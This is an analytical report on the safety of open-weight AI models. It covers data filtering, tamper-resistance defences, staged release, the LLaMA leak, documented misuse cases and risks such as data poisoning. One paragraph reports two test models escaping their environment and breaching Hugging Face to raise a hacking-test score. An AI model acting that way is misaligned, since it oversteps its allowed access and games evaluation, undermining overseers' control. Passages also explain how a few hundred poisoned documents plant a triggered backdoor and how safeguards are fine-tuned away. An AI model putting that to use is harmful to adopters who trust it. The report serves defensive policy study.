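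Developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, which works with genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins. Another team later improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done, so it is hard to say how much protection the filter had provided.

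### Why did filtering do so little for gpt-oss?

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss look much less encouraging. Wallace and colleagues report that the company removed hazardous biological material with filters built for GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar scores on general tests, whose biology data the company had not cut this way. With refusals removed from both, the two were about equally good at biology. The team concluded that the cut had no substantial effect.

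This comparison is weaker evidence against filtering than it first appears, because it mainly tested the effect of halving the biology data, whereas filtering tries to remove every document on a subject. A fact that appears in a thousand documents will still appear in about five hundred after a random half is removed, and a model can learn it from those. The two models may also have differed in other ways, while O'Brien and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with and without the filter.

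Casper and colleagues conclude that success may depend on how a developer filters the data. They find precise comparisons difficult because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed. Wallace and colleagues add that, because halving the biology data made so little difference, an attacker may not gain much by adding more.

The model's size and ability may also affect how well filtering works. *Deep Ignorance* used models that were weak even for their size, and Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on 31 July 2026, raises the possibility that a capable model could work out what the filter removed. The early evidence on size is fairly encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents and found that filtering held back larger models more than smaller ones.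 However, their largest model had only 1.8 billion weights, far fewer than the models that worry governments.

### Which dangers can a filter remove?

Filtering seems to work best on detailed factual knowledge that comes from a small share of the training data. Much biological knowledge is like this. A model can't easily deduce which conditions make a laboratory procedure work, because scientists found them by experiment and recorded them in particular papers.

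Filtering training data works less well against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a model can learn such behaviour from very little data because it requires no precise knowledge. Some exposure to harmful text may even help a model recognise and reject it.

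A filter can also fail because its target is too narrow. Casper and colleagues report that filtering whole areas of science or engineering has produced more durable safeguards than filtering niche topics. But filtering a whole area also removes harmless knowledge from the model, which is a drawback for a hospital or university that wants to use it.

Hacking is probably the hardest of the main dangers to guard against. Finding flaws in a program takes many of the same skills as writing or repairing a program, and developers want their models to be good programmers. Models can also acquire these skills late in training. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to training after the original stage, since both models have the same base. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting software flaws.

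The card describes this as an "emergent" ability that grew faster than the company expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.AI had specifically trained the model to find weaknesses by having it practise in controlled environments. A developer can leave out that practice, but removing everything that makes the model good at programming would be much harder, and an attacker could provide the practice later.

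### Training a model to resist tampering

Some developers try to protect a model after it has learned dangerous material. They aim to change the weights so that an attacker needs far more data, computing power or skill to bring the dangerous behaviour back. Ideally, an attack would require almost as many resources as training a new model.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, introduced TAR, a prominent method. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, then adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack makes less progress. The team presented TAR as the first method to withstand the team's tests, and as evidence that tamper resistance was a tractable problem.

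In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues reported in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that such tests could make safeguards look much more durable than they were. A defence might survive one set of fine-tuning settings and fail under another. O'Brien and colleagues cite this work as showing that TAR struggled against fine-tuning and damaged a model's fluency and unrelated abilities. They left TAR out of their own comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate.

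Attackers have an advantage because they act after the developer has published the model. The developer can train it to resist certain attacks, but anyone can then look for others. Casper and colleagues note that inventors of defences often report that their methods resist further training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while independent testers have found that the best methods last only several hundred training steps.

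Unlearning methods, which try to make a finished model forget a subject, have similar problems. Tse and colleagues report that these methods tend to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods.

By 2026 researchers could compare defences more systematically. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences. For each combination of model and attack, they searched many settings for the most damaging one. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test, because a badly damaged model might comply with every request without giving useful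 answers.

Every model reached a score above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR, the best of the five defences, lowered the worst score for one of Meta's Llama 3 models by 0.12. Few developers would accept so little protection in exchange for the loss of accuracy, because even before any attack, the TAR version got only about 18% of the general knowledge questions right, compared with 45% for the original. Most of the drop came from wrong answers, and part of it from failing to give answers in the requested format.

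Hossain and colleagues also ran their own tests of seven defences on three models, and no defence withstood full-strength attacks. Some helped against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. One method, once tuned, reduced an Alibaba model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Defences like this could help companies avoid weakening a model's refusals by accident, but they offer little protection against a capable attacker.

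Most of the tested models had 8 billion weights or fewer, but early tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights gave similar results. The study was about refusals, so its findings are not evidence against filtering.

A newer approach is to suppress knowledge during the original training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical text and then, at intervals during training, adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting such text. The aim was to make medical knowledge hard to add later, as well as absent at first. In a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to reach the performance of an unfiltered model as they did when the text had only been filtered out. The model also retained somewhat less from the rest of its training, though this trade-off improved in larger models. The result is promising, but given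 the history of this field, the method needs testing by people who are trying to break it.

### Withholding part of the model

Filtering denies dangerous knowledge to everyone, including vaccine researchers and security teams. A developer could instead confine that knowledge to a separate part of the model, publish the weights without that part, and offer the complete model to approved users through hosted access.

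*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called GRAM, which adds a small module to each layer of the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, it uses both its general weights and its virology module to predict the next word, but the training changes mainly the module. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in weights that the developer can delete.

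The team tested GRAM on a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised programming. Deleting the modules removed almost as much ability as leaving the data out of training, and the model's general performance stayed close to normal. The removal also withstood hostile fine-tuning about as well as filtering out the data did. With an unlearning method tested for comparison, the model recovered nearly all of the ability it was supposed to have lost.

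With GRAM, a developer can train a model once and produce many versions of it. Four modules give 16 possible combinations, and filtering would need a separate training run for each. GRAM also works better with poorly labelled data. In a test with the labels removed from half of the training text, it isolated the sensitive subjects better than filtering, which let the unlabelled material through.

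The method worked on models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. As models grew, those without the virology module fell further behind complete models on that subject. However, even with the module removed, larger models were still better at virology than smaller ones.

Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used GRAM in any Claude model or tested it on a model as large as the leading ones. The experiments measured how well models predicted text, not whether they could help with a real task. The researchers also do not yet know how best to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions. Some abilities, likely including hacking, may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

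Even if GRAM works at full size, it will probably be weak, as filtering is, when a user supplies the missing information. The withheld module would also need strong protection, because anyone who stole it could put it back into the published model.

Casper and colleagues discuss other ways of releasing only part of a model. In a split deployment, users run some layers on their own machines and the developer keeps the rest on a server. The developer can still revoke access, but the two machines have to exchange data for every token, which makes the model slow. Attackers can also reconstruct the missing layers if the developer withholds too small a part of the model, and researchers don't yet know how large that part must be to be safe. Another option is to encrypt the weights so that users can run the model only with the developer's help. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions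 of weights, thousands of times smaller than today's leading ones.

### What can developers learn from a staged release?

In a staged release, the developer first hosts the model for a small group of users, then publishes the weights if the results are acceptable. Until the weights are published, the developer can still fix the model, tighten its filters or stop the release.

Thinking Machines proposes four kinds of limited access, each with a different purpose:

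- Defenders get early hosted access so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing.
- Approved defenders can fine-tune the model on the developer's service, for example to build tools that detect attacks. The developer also sees what customised versions can do.
- Approved safety researchers can examine the weights directly. They can find out how easily the refusals come off and how dangerous the model could become.
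- The public gets monitored access, which shows the developer how people try to misuse the model while it can still block them.

Thinking Machines does not treat these as a fixed sequence that must end in publication. The plan fits its commercial interests, since it sells a hosted fine-tuning service, but the reasoning is sound. Hosted fine-tuning reveals more about a model's possible uses than ordinary hosted access does, and the provider can still revoke access.

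Before publishing Inkling, the company gave four outside organisations early access to look for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, help with weapons and hacking, and signs that the model might deceive or sabotage its users. The company also trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, and found them no more dangerous than existing open-weight models. Casper and colleagues had known of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported this kind of test before release.

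Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 shows how the stages can work for a model with stronger hacking skills. On 14 August 2026 the company said it would delay the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, Axios reported. According to Tse and colleagues, approved security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, access then widened to more users, and the weights came last. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which wrote the framework with Z.AI, believed that no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

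Z.AI also published a ledger of 2,436 weaknesses in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. The ledger could be very useful to defenders, but two weeks is little time to repair so many flaws and get the fixes to users.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for hacking. Z.AI's approach gave defenders a short head start. After that, people who had the model could remove the safeguards Z.AI had added against malicious requests.

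A monitored stage may also give a developer false reassurance. A malicious user who expects the weights to be published in two weeks has a good reason to wait, so a lack of serious misuse on a hosted service is weak evidence of how the model will be used after release. Tests by skilled outsiders who try to misuse the model are probably more informative.

Delay is useful mainly if bad results could change the decision. Thinking Machines acknowledges it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or what should stop a release. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, points out that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more testing but judged the results by its own rules, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released similar models without comparable tests. The article calls for shared standards, with stricter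 conditions for more capable models.

### The LLaMA leak and the limits of gated release

Özcan and colleagues also suggest that developers might one day give the weights of some advanced models only to verified users with approved purposes. This kind of gated release can keep out casual misusers and give the developer a list of recipients, but it works only as long as no recipient shares the files.

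Meta's first LLaMA model is the best-known failure to restrict access to weights. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Researchers had to apply for access, which Meta granted case by case and only for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

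Meta asked some websites to remove copies and continued to review applications, but anyone who found the link could now download the model without applying. Within weeks, programmers had published software that ran the smaller versions on ordinary laptops. The licence still formally applied, but in practice Meta could no longer choose who used the model.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak is:

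1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 recipients and about 63% with 1,000. These figures are only illustrative, because real recipients are not equally careful and thieves can break into their computers. But they show why access restrictions that work for a few laboratories may fail for a whole research community.

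A hidden mark in each recipient's copy might help a developer find out who leaked it and discourage carelessness, but it would not undo the leak. Hosted access avoids the problem for most purposes because approved users never receive the weights. Researchers who need to study a model's internal workings could do so on the developer's computers, which is less convenient but leaves far fewer copies to steal.

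## What harm has been traced to models with public weights?

The best-documented harm from open-weight models is their use to make sexual abuse images of children and fake sexual images of real people, mostly women. Hackers and propagandists have used open-weight models too, but in most of those cases either the public weights made little difference or nobody has established how the attackers ran the model. No one has publicly traced a biological attack to any AI model.

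To link a harm to public weights, investigators have to identify the model and then work out whether the offender ran a private copy or used a company's service. Many published cases name the model but not how the offender accessed it.

### Sexual abuse images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, has tracked AI-generated abuse images since 2023. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open models as still "the tool of choice" for offenders who make these images, because the models run privately and without moderation. Casper and colleagues likewise call altered open-weight image models the most common tool for making them.

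Much of the evidence comes from the forums where offenders exchange models. In December 2025 IWF analysts found 202 models on a single dark web forum, including some that reproduced the faces of known abuse victims and child actors. Image files sometimes contain hidden details of the model and software that made them, but offenders can delete them. Police also find evidence on suspects' computers. In May 2024 American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with making thousands of abuse images using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, and cited material from his laptop.

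On some forums, offenders warn one another against hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and ban members who try to use them, because a company could trace the requests. A private copy of a model with public weights avoids that risk, and also lets an offender fine-tune the model on images of a particular child. The IWF has found free models trained on the abuse images of a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and people who have those models can still produce new images of her.

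The amount of AI-generated child sexual abuse material is growing quickly. In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. In the first six months of 2026, analysts assessed another 6,310 images, about 40% more than the roughly 4,500 images (excluding videos) in all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (bdnews24.com, 2026).

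IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that its video count depends on where analysts look and what the public reports. It also notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025. Analysts cannot see images that offenders keep on their own devices or share through encrypted networks. The totals show that the harm is growing, but not what share of it comes from public weights, because they do not separate open-weight models from other tools.

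Images that children report themselves are even harder to link to a model. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cites 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these may involve ordinary photo editing. In a 2023 case in Spain described by the IWF, 20 girls reported that boys had used "nudify" apps, which turn a photograph into a fake nude. The harm is well documented, but the IWF's account does not identify the model behind the apps.

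### Deepfakes of adults

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied models published for making deepfake images. They found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022.

About 80% of these models were small add-on files. To make one, a person fine-tunes a public image model on pictures of someone and saves the changes in a separate file. This can take as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a consumer computer. The add-on works only with the original model, so people could not trade these files and run them at home if the original model's weights were not public.

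The researchers also examined 15,349 variants of two popular families of open-weight image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They classed about 2,000 as deepfake models based on their names and descriptions, and 96% of these depicted women. Flux came out in August 2024, and by December, 44% of that month's new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted real people.

Some of the people in the "Celebrity" models were barely famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. A small group of users made many of the uploads, and one person had published 975 models.

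Hawkins and colleagues did not run any of the models, for ethical reasons, so their figures count models and downloads, not images or victims. The download figures are good evidence of demand but a poor guide to how many people were harmed, and some users may have made nothing sexual. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and very few had a more explicit one. But Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid obvious labels. The study also left out models that people shared privately.

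Civitai banned models of real people altogether in May 2025. Two months later 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face. The ban probably still deterred some casual users.

### Hacking and malware

LameHug is the clearest case of malware that uses an open-weight model. CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, reported it in July 2025 after attackers emailed it to government bodies while posing as a ministry official. The program sent prepared requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba, and ran the commands it got back, which gathered information about the computer and copied documents. CERT-UA attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence.

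Investigators could easily identify the model because its name was in the malware's code. The code also showed that the attackers used the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, so the company could have cut them off once it knew. Public weights mattered only indirectly, by allowing a company other than Alibaba to host the model. The model also seems to have contributed little, because programmers have long written commands like these directly into malware. Commands that change each time may, however, be harder for security software to recognise.

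Attackers can do the same with a closed model. In November 2025, Google described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that prompted Gemini to rewrite the program's code to avoid detection. Google disabled the accounts and other resources connected to it.

Larger operations came to light in 2026. In July, *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking attacker had used DeepSeek's models to run attacks on Asian organisations. In August, a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), described state-affiliated groups that had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to write malicious software.

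The finding came from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company. A Japanese-language summary, BigGo ファイナンス's *中国系国家ハッカー、DeepSeek AI活用で攻撃量が倍増＝研究者* (2026), reports that the groups chose DeepSeek for its performance, low cost and relatively weak restrictions on hacking. It also mentions a case documented by Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, in which AI agents using DeepSeek targeted more than 460 systems. Some of these accounts may describe the same attacks, so they should not be counted as separate incidents.

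These cases are serious, but they are weak evidence of harm from public weights. DeepSeek offers its models as downloads and through its own hosted service, and the reports do not establish which the hackers used. If they used the hosted service, the problem was weak enforcement rather than public weights. The timing of the increase also does not prove that AI caused it, since the groups could have grown or changed their targets in the same period.

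### Criminal chatbots

Some criminals sell access to chatbots they advertise as unrestricted. The best-known early example was WormGPT, which the security company SlashNext described in July 2023. Its seller said it used GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. SlashNext asked it to write a fraudulent email to a company employee and found the result persuasive. The seller closed the service a few weeks later, after press attention.

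Other sellers reused the name WormGPT. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer versions and extracted their hidden instructions. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and the other on xAI's closed model Grok. Casper and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people fine-tune open-weight models for malicious tasks. The Grok version shows that a seller can also jailbreak a model that another company hosts.

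Public weights make such a chatbot a more reliable product to sell, because no provider can shut down the underlying model. The buyer still depends on the seller, who may keep records or disappear with the money. The sale of a chatbot doesn't show that anyone completed a crime with it, and none of these investigations linked a chatbot to a particular theft or fraud. Ordinary models will also write a persuasive email if the request looks innocent.

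### The ransomware that was a university experiment

In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them. PromptLock used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, which an attacker could run privately, to write the scripts that searched for files and encrypted them.

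ESET had found PromptLock on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking. The company had not seen the program in any real attack and said it looked like a prototype. Reporters focused more on the word "first". About a week later, researchers at New York University explained that they had built the program for a study and uploaded it during testing.

ESET had identified the model correctly, and the prototype was evidence that such an attack was possible, but there was no criminal or victim. Anyone who counted incidents from that week's headlines would have recorded a case of open-weight misuse that never happened. Checking whether investigators found a new kind of AI malware on a victim's computer or only in a collection of uploaded files can help avoid this mistake.

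### Propaganda from private models

A Russian propaganda network called CopyCop is a clearer example of private use. It runs websites that imitate local news outlets and fills them with AI-written articles. In 2024 the American security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop was probably using OpenAI's models. By September 2025 the company had concluded that CopyCop was running its own "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama 3 and had added at least 200 websites since March.

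Public weights mattered here because the network no longer depended on a Western company that could ban it. They may not have let it do much that was new, since it had already been producing articles with a hosted model. The number of websites is also a poor measure of influence, because a network can publish thousands of articles that few people read or believe.

### How much do armed groups use open-weight models?

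There is much less evidence about armed groups. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) began a project on the subject with *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), which asked how malicious actors could get access to AI. Lopez Conte's *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, which UNIDIR published in November 2026, assesses the growing risk that open-source AI will spread among malicious non-state groups, but does not count attacks. Its summary warns that policy has not kept pace.

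Claims about current misuse tend to concern AI in general rather than models with public weights. The Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security (JISS, 2025) describes Latin American drug cartels adopting AI and cyber tools against local security forces, and far-right groups using similar tools against governments. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps websites deal with extremist material, said in 2023 that it had collected more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and violent extremist sources. Neither finding shows that the groups needed public weights, because hosted models can also produce text and images.

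Drones are a more specific worry. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, suggests that drones could easily be imagined running open-source vision models to tell vehicles apart by size. Public weights would matter a great deal for such a weapon because it would have to work without an internet connection. Refusals would not prevent this use, since recognising a vehicle is an ordinary task for a vision model. But the article describes a possibility, and building a weapon that works reliably is much harder than imagining one.

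### Misuse of closed models

Some of the most detailed accounts of AI-assisted hacking involve closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. In November it described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The groups that TeamT5 studied also use ChatGPT and Claude Code when useful, according to BigGo ファイナンス.

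Closed models have also contributed to physical violence. Las Vegas police said that a man who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in January 2025 had used ChatGPT to ask about explosives. OpenAI replied that the answers contained information already available online and that the model had also given warnings. The man used the model but might have managed without it, so the case raises the same question of marginal risk as open-weight models do.

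Hosted services can also produce sexual imagery on a very large scale if their safeguards are weak. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated these totals from a sample, so they are not comparable with the IWF's counts of images that analysts checked individually. The forum warnings against Grok therefore do not represent all offenders, since only those who value anonymity avoid hosted services and the rest use whatever is convenient.

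*Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, reported that in July 2026 two closed OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for information that would raise their scores on a hacking test. This was a testing accident with no malicious user, so it should not be counted as misuse. Hugging Face used Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 to help investigate and contain the breach, which is a documented case of an open-weight model helping a defender.

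### Why can't incident counts settle which is used more?

The number of recorded incidents depends on how often people misuse a model and on how often someone else finds out:

recorded cases = actual cases × chance that someone detects, identifies and publishes each case

If companies that host models look for abuse and publish what they find, even a failed attempt may enter the public record. No company monitors private copies in this way. No one knows the real numbers, but suppose people misuse hosted models 1,000 times and 10% of cases become public, while they misuse private copies 3,000 times and 1% become public. The public record would then contain 100 cases from hosted models and 30 from private copies, even though misuse of private copies was three times as common.

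Private misuse usually comes to light when it involves something outside the user's computer. The Wisconsin case began after Instagram reported the man's account. In February 2025 OpenAI found a Chinese surveillance tool that seemed to run on one of Meta's Llama models, but only because its operators had used ChatGPT to help debug its code. More careful users would have left neither clue. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish, which would leave more cases unrecorded.

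The bias can also work against open-weight models. Some hosted providers publish little about misuse, and companies have commercial reasons to avoid drawing attention to their failures. An open-weight model can also be easy to identify if its name appears in a piece of malware or its modified files circulate on a forum. The DeepSeek cases cannot be classed as misuse of either hosted or open-weight models until someone establishes how the hackers ran the models.

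The many reports about ChatGPT and Claude do not show that closed models are more dangerous, nor do they prove that a vast amount of hidden misuse is taking place on private computers. The evidence is better for child abuse imagery, because investigators can read offenders' own explanations of why they prefer private models. No comparable evidence exists for most hacking groups, whose choice of model seems to depend on the task, the price and the chance of getting caught.

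### Feared harm in biology

The concern about biological weapons rests on tests of what models can do, expert judgement and hypothetical scenarios, because there is no known attack to study. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, treats the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, as still to come. It offers two imagined scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack might happen.

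The lack of an attack is only limited reassurance. Until recently, open-weight models may have been too weak to make much difference, so the years without an attack don't show what stronger models could do. Attacks of this kind are also rare and require materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so a model could raise the risk substantially without any visible effect for years.

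People disagree about how much evidence a government or developer should wait for. Those who favour caution point out that published weights cannot be recalled and that one successful attack could kill a very large number of people. Critics can reply that this reasoning could justify restrictions for almost any imagined disaster, while the harm to researchers and defenders is certain and immediate. The critics are right that a frightening scenario is not enough, but demanding an actual attack as proof would be unreasonable. Better evidence would come from measuring how much a model with its safeguards removed helps people with relevant practical tasks, compared with the tools they already have.

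## What security weaknesses come with adopting a partly open model?

An organisation that downloads a model in good faith takes on four main security weaknesses. The model may have hidden behaviour that nobody can trace without the training data. It may follow instructions that a stranger has slipped into an email or web page. It may stop refusing dangerous requests after harmless fine-tuning. The files and programs needed to run it may also contain ordinary software faults.

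Closed models have versions of all four weaknesses, but their providers do much of the work of finding and fixing them. With a downloaded model, the adopter has to do most of that work.

### How does poisoned training data create a backdoor?

Poisoning means putting harmful examples into a model's training data. To create a backdoor this way, an attacker writes documents in which a chosen phrase, the trigger, comes just before some unwanted behaviour. A model that trains on enough of these documents learns the connection. It behaves normally until the phrase appears in a prompt, so a company can run all the usual tests without finding the backdoor.

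Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the number of malicious samples an attacker needs stays nearly the same as the amount of training text grows. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount for a large model.

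Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger. Using 250 documents was enough at every model size, but using 100 was not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the effect. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

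Poisoning therefore becomes easier, in a sense, as models grow. Developers gather more text from more places, while the attacker needs about the same number of documents. But the study has some important limits:

- The team did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into a polite assistant. Earlier research on this is inconclusive. In a related test, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.
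- Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. A backdoor that makes a model sabotage one kind of task might need many more documents.
- The largest model had 13 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained a Llama 3.1 model to refuse dangerous requests unless the trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The poisoned models did about as well as unpoisoned ones on standard tests. The team got similar results when it fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's service.

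Publishing a model's weights lets anyone download the model, fine-tune a backdoor into it and upload the result under a similar name. This adds to a risk that closed and open-weight models share, which is picking up a backdoor from web text. Adopters often choose a copy that a stranger has compressed or adapted. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a German article about one of Alibaba's models, mentions numerous compressed versions and programming variants of that model.

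A backdoor is harder to investigate when the training data is withheld. An adopter who notices strange behaviour can't search the data for its source or rule out that someone planted it. Customers of a closed model have the same problem, though the model's developer can search the data.

A simple precaution is to download the model from its original developer and compare the files' digital fingerprints with the ones the developer published. A match shows that nobody has changed the files since publication, but it does not detect problems that arose during training.

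### How well does weight inspection find backdoors?

Inspecting the weights can reveal some simple backdoors, but as of 2026 no method can show that a large model has none. This is because a backdoor is a small effect spread across billions of numbers, rather than a separate piece of code that someone can find and delete. The inspector also usually doesn't know what triggers the backdoor or what it does.

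Microsoft researchers published one of the more practical methods for finding backdoors in February 2026. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then checks whether any fragment causes unusual patterns in the model's internal calculations and answers. The team tested it on models with up to 14 billion weights. It works best when the trigger always produces much the same output, so a backdoor that makes code slightly less secure would be harder to find.

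In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone could plant a backdoor in certain simple networks and no efficient test could detect it, even with full access to the weights. The proof does not cover today's language models, but it suggests that even better scanners may never completely rule out backdoors.

Open weights are an advantage here because outsiders can run a scanner on the model, while customers of a closed model have to rely on the provider to do so.

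Nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model by August 2026, according to a Rest of World report summarised in Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). American officials nonetheless cite backdoors as a reason to restrict these models. The lack of a known case is only moderately reassuring because detection is so unreliable. But it is still evidence against backdoors, and officials who claim that a particular model has one should have evidence beyond its country of origin.

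### Do some models write worse code for certain users?

A model can also have triggers that nobody intended. CrowdStrike, an American security company, found what appear to be some in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the company gave the model 50 programming tasks and added different phrases about whom the code was for, which were irrelevant to the tasks. It ran each of the 121 variations five times on every task, for a total of 30,250 answers.

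When the prompt contained no such phrase, 19% of the model's answers had serious security flaws. The share rose to 27.2% when the code was supposedly for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code.

In one test, CrowdStrike asked the model to build a website for a Uyghur group. The site worked, but anyone could open its administrator's page. CrowdStrike repeated the test several times and found severe flaws every time. Websites the model built for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

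The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Each variation produced only 250 answers, so chance could account for part of the difference between 19% and 27.2%, especially because CrowdStrike seems to have picked out one of the largest gaps among many. Another AI model graded the code, and it was right about whether code was vulnerable in 91% of the 85 cases that a person checked.

CrowdStrike did not know what caused the effect and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It thought the effect was more likely an unintended result of training the model to follow Chinese rules on political content. The model might have learned to associate certain groups with something bad, and then behaved badly in general when a prompt mentioned them. Anyone with the training data and code could test this explanation, but DeepSeek has not released either.

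Two studies from 2026 found a similar pattern in newer models. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the code was for an American federal agency, one Chinese model produced 130% more vulnerabilities, and two others produced 20% and 5% more. The number did not change for the fourth, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and did not rise for Claude. None of the models wrote a backdoor into the code, but standard security scanners missed many of the flaws.

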